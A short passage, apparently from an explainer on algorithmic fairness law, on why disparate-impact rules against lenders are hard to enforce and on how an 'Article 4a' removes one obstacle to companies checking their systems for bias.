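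Enforcing a legal duty to prevent harmful outcomes depends on comparing outcomes across groups. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so they and their critics have to estimate it from names and addresses. The comparison also usually leaves out people who never applied. Enforcement also requires someone to bring a case, but one applicant's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and a federal agency that has stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules will not sue on the applicant's behalf.

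Fear of liability can also discourage a company from looking for bias. A lender that never estimates its applicants' race has no record of a racial gap that anyone could use against it. Article 4a removes one legal obstacle to looking, but it does not require companies to look if their systems are not high-risk.
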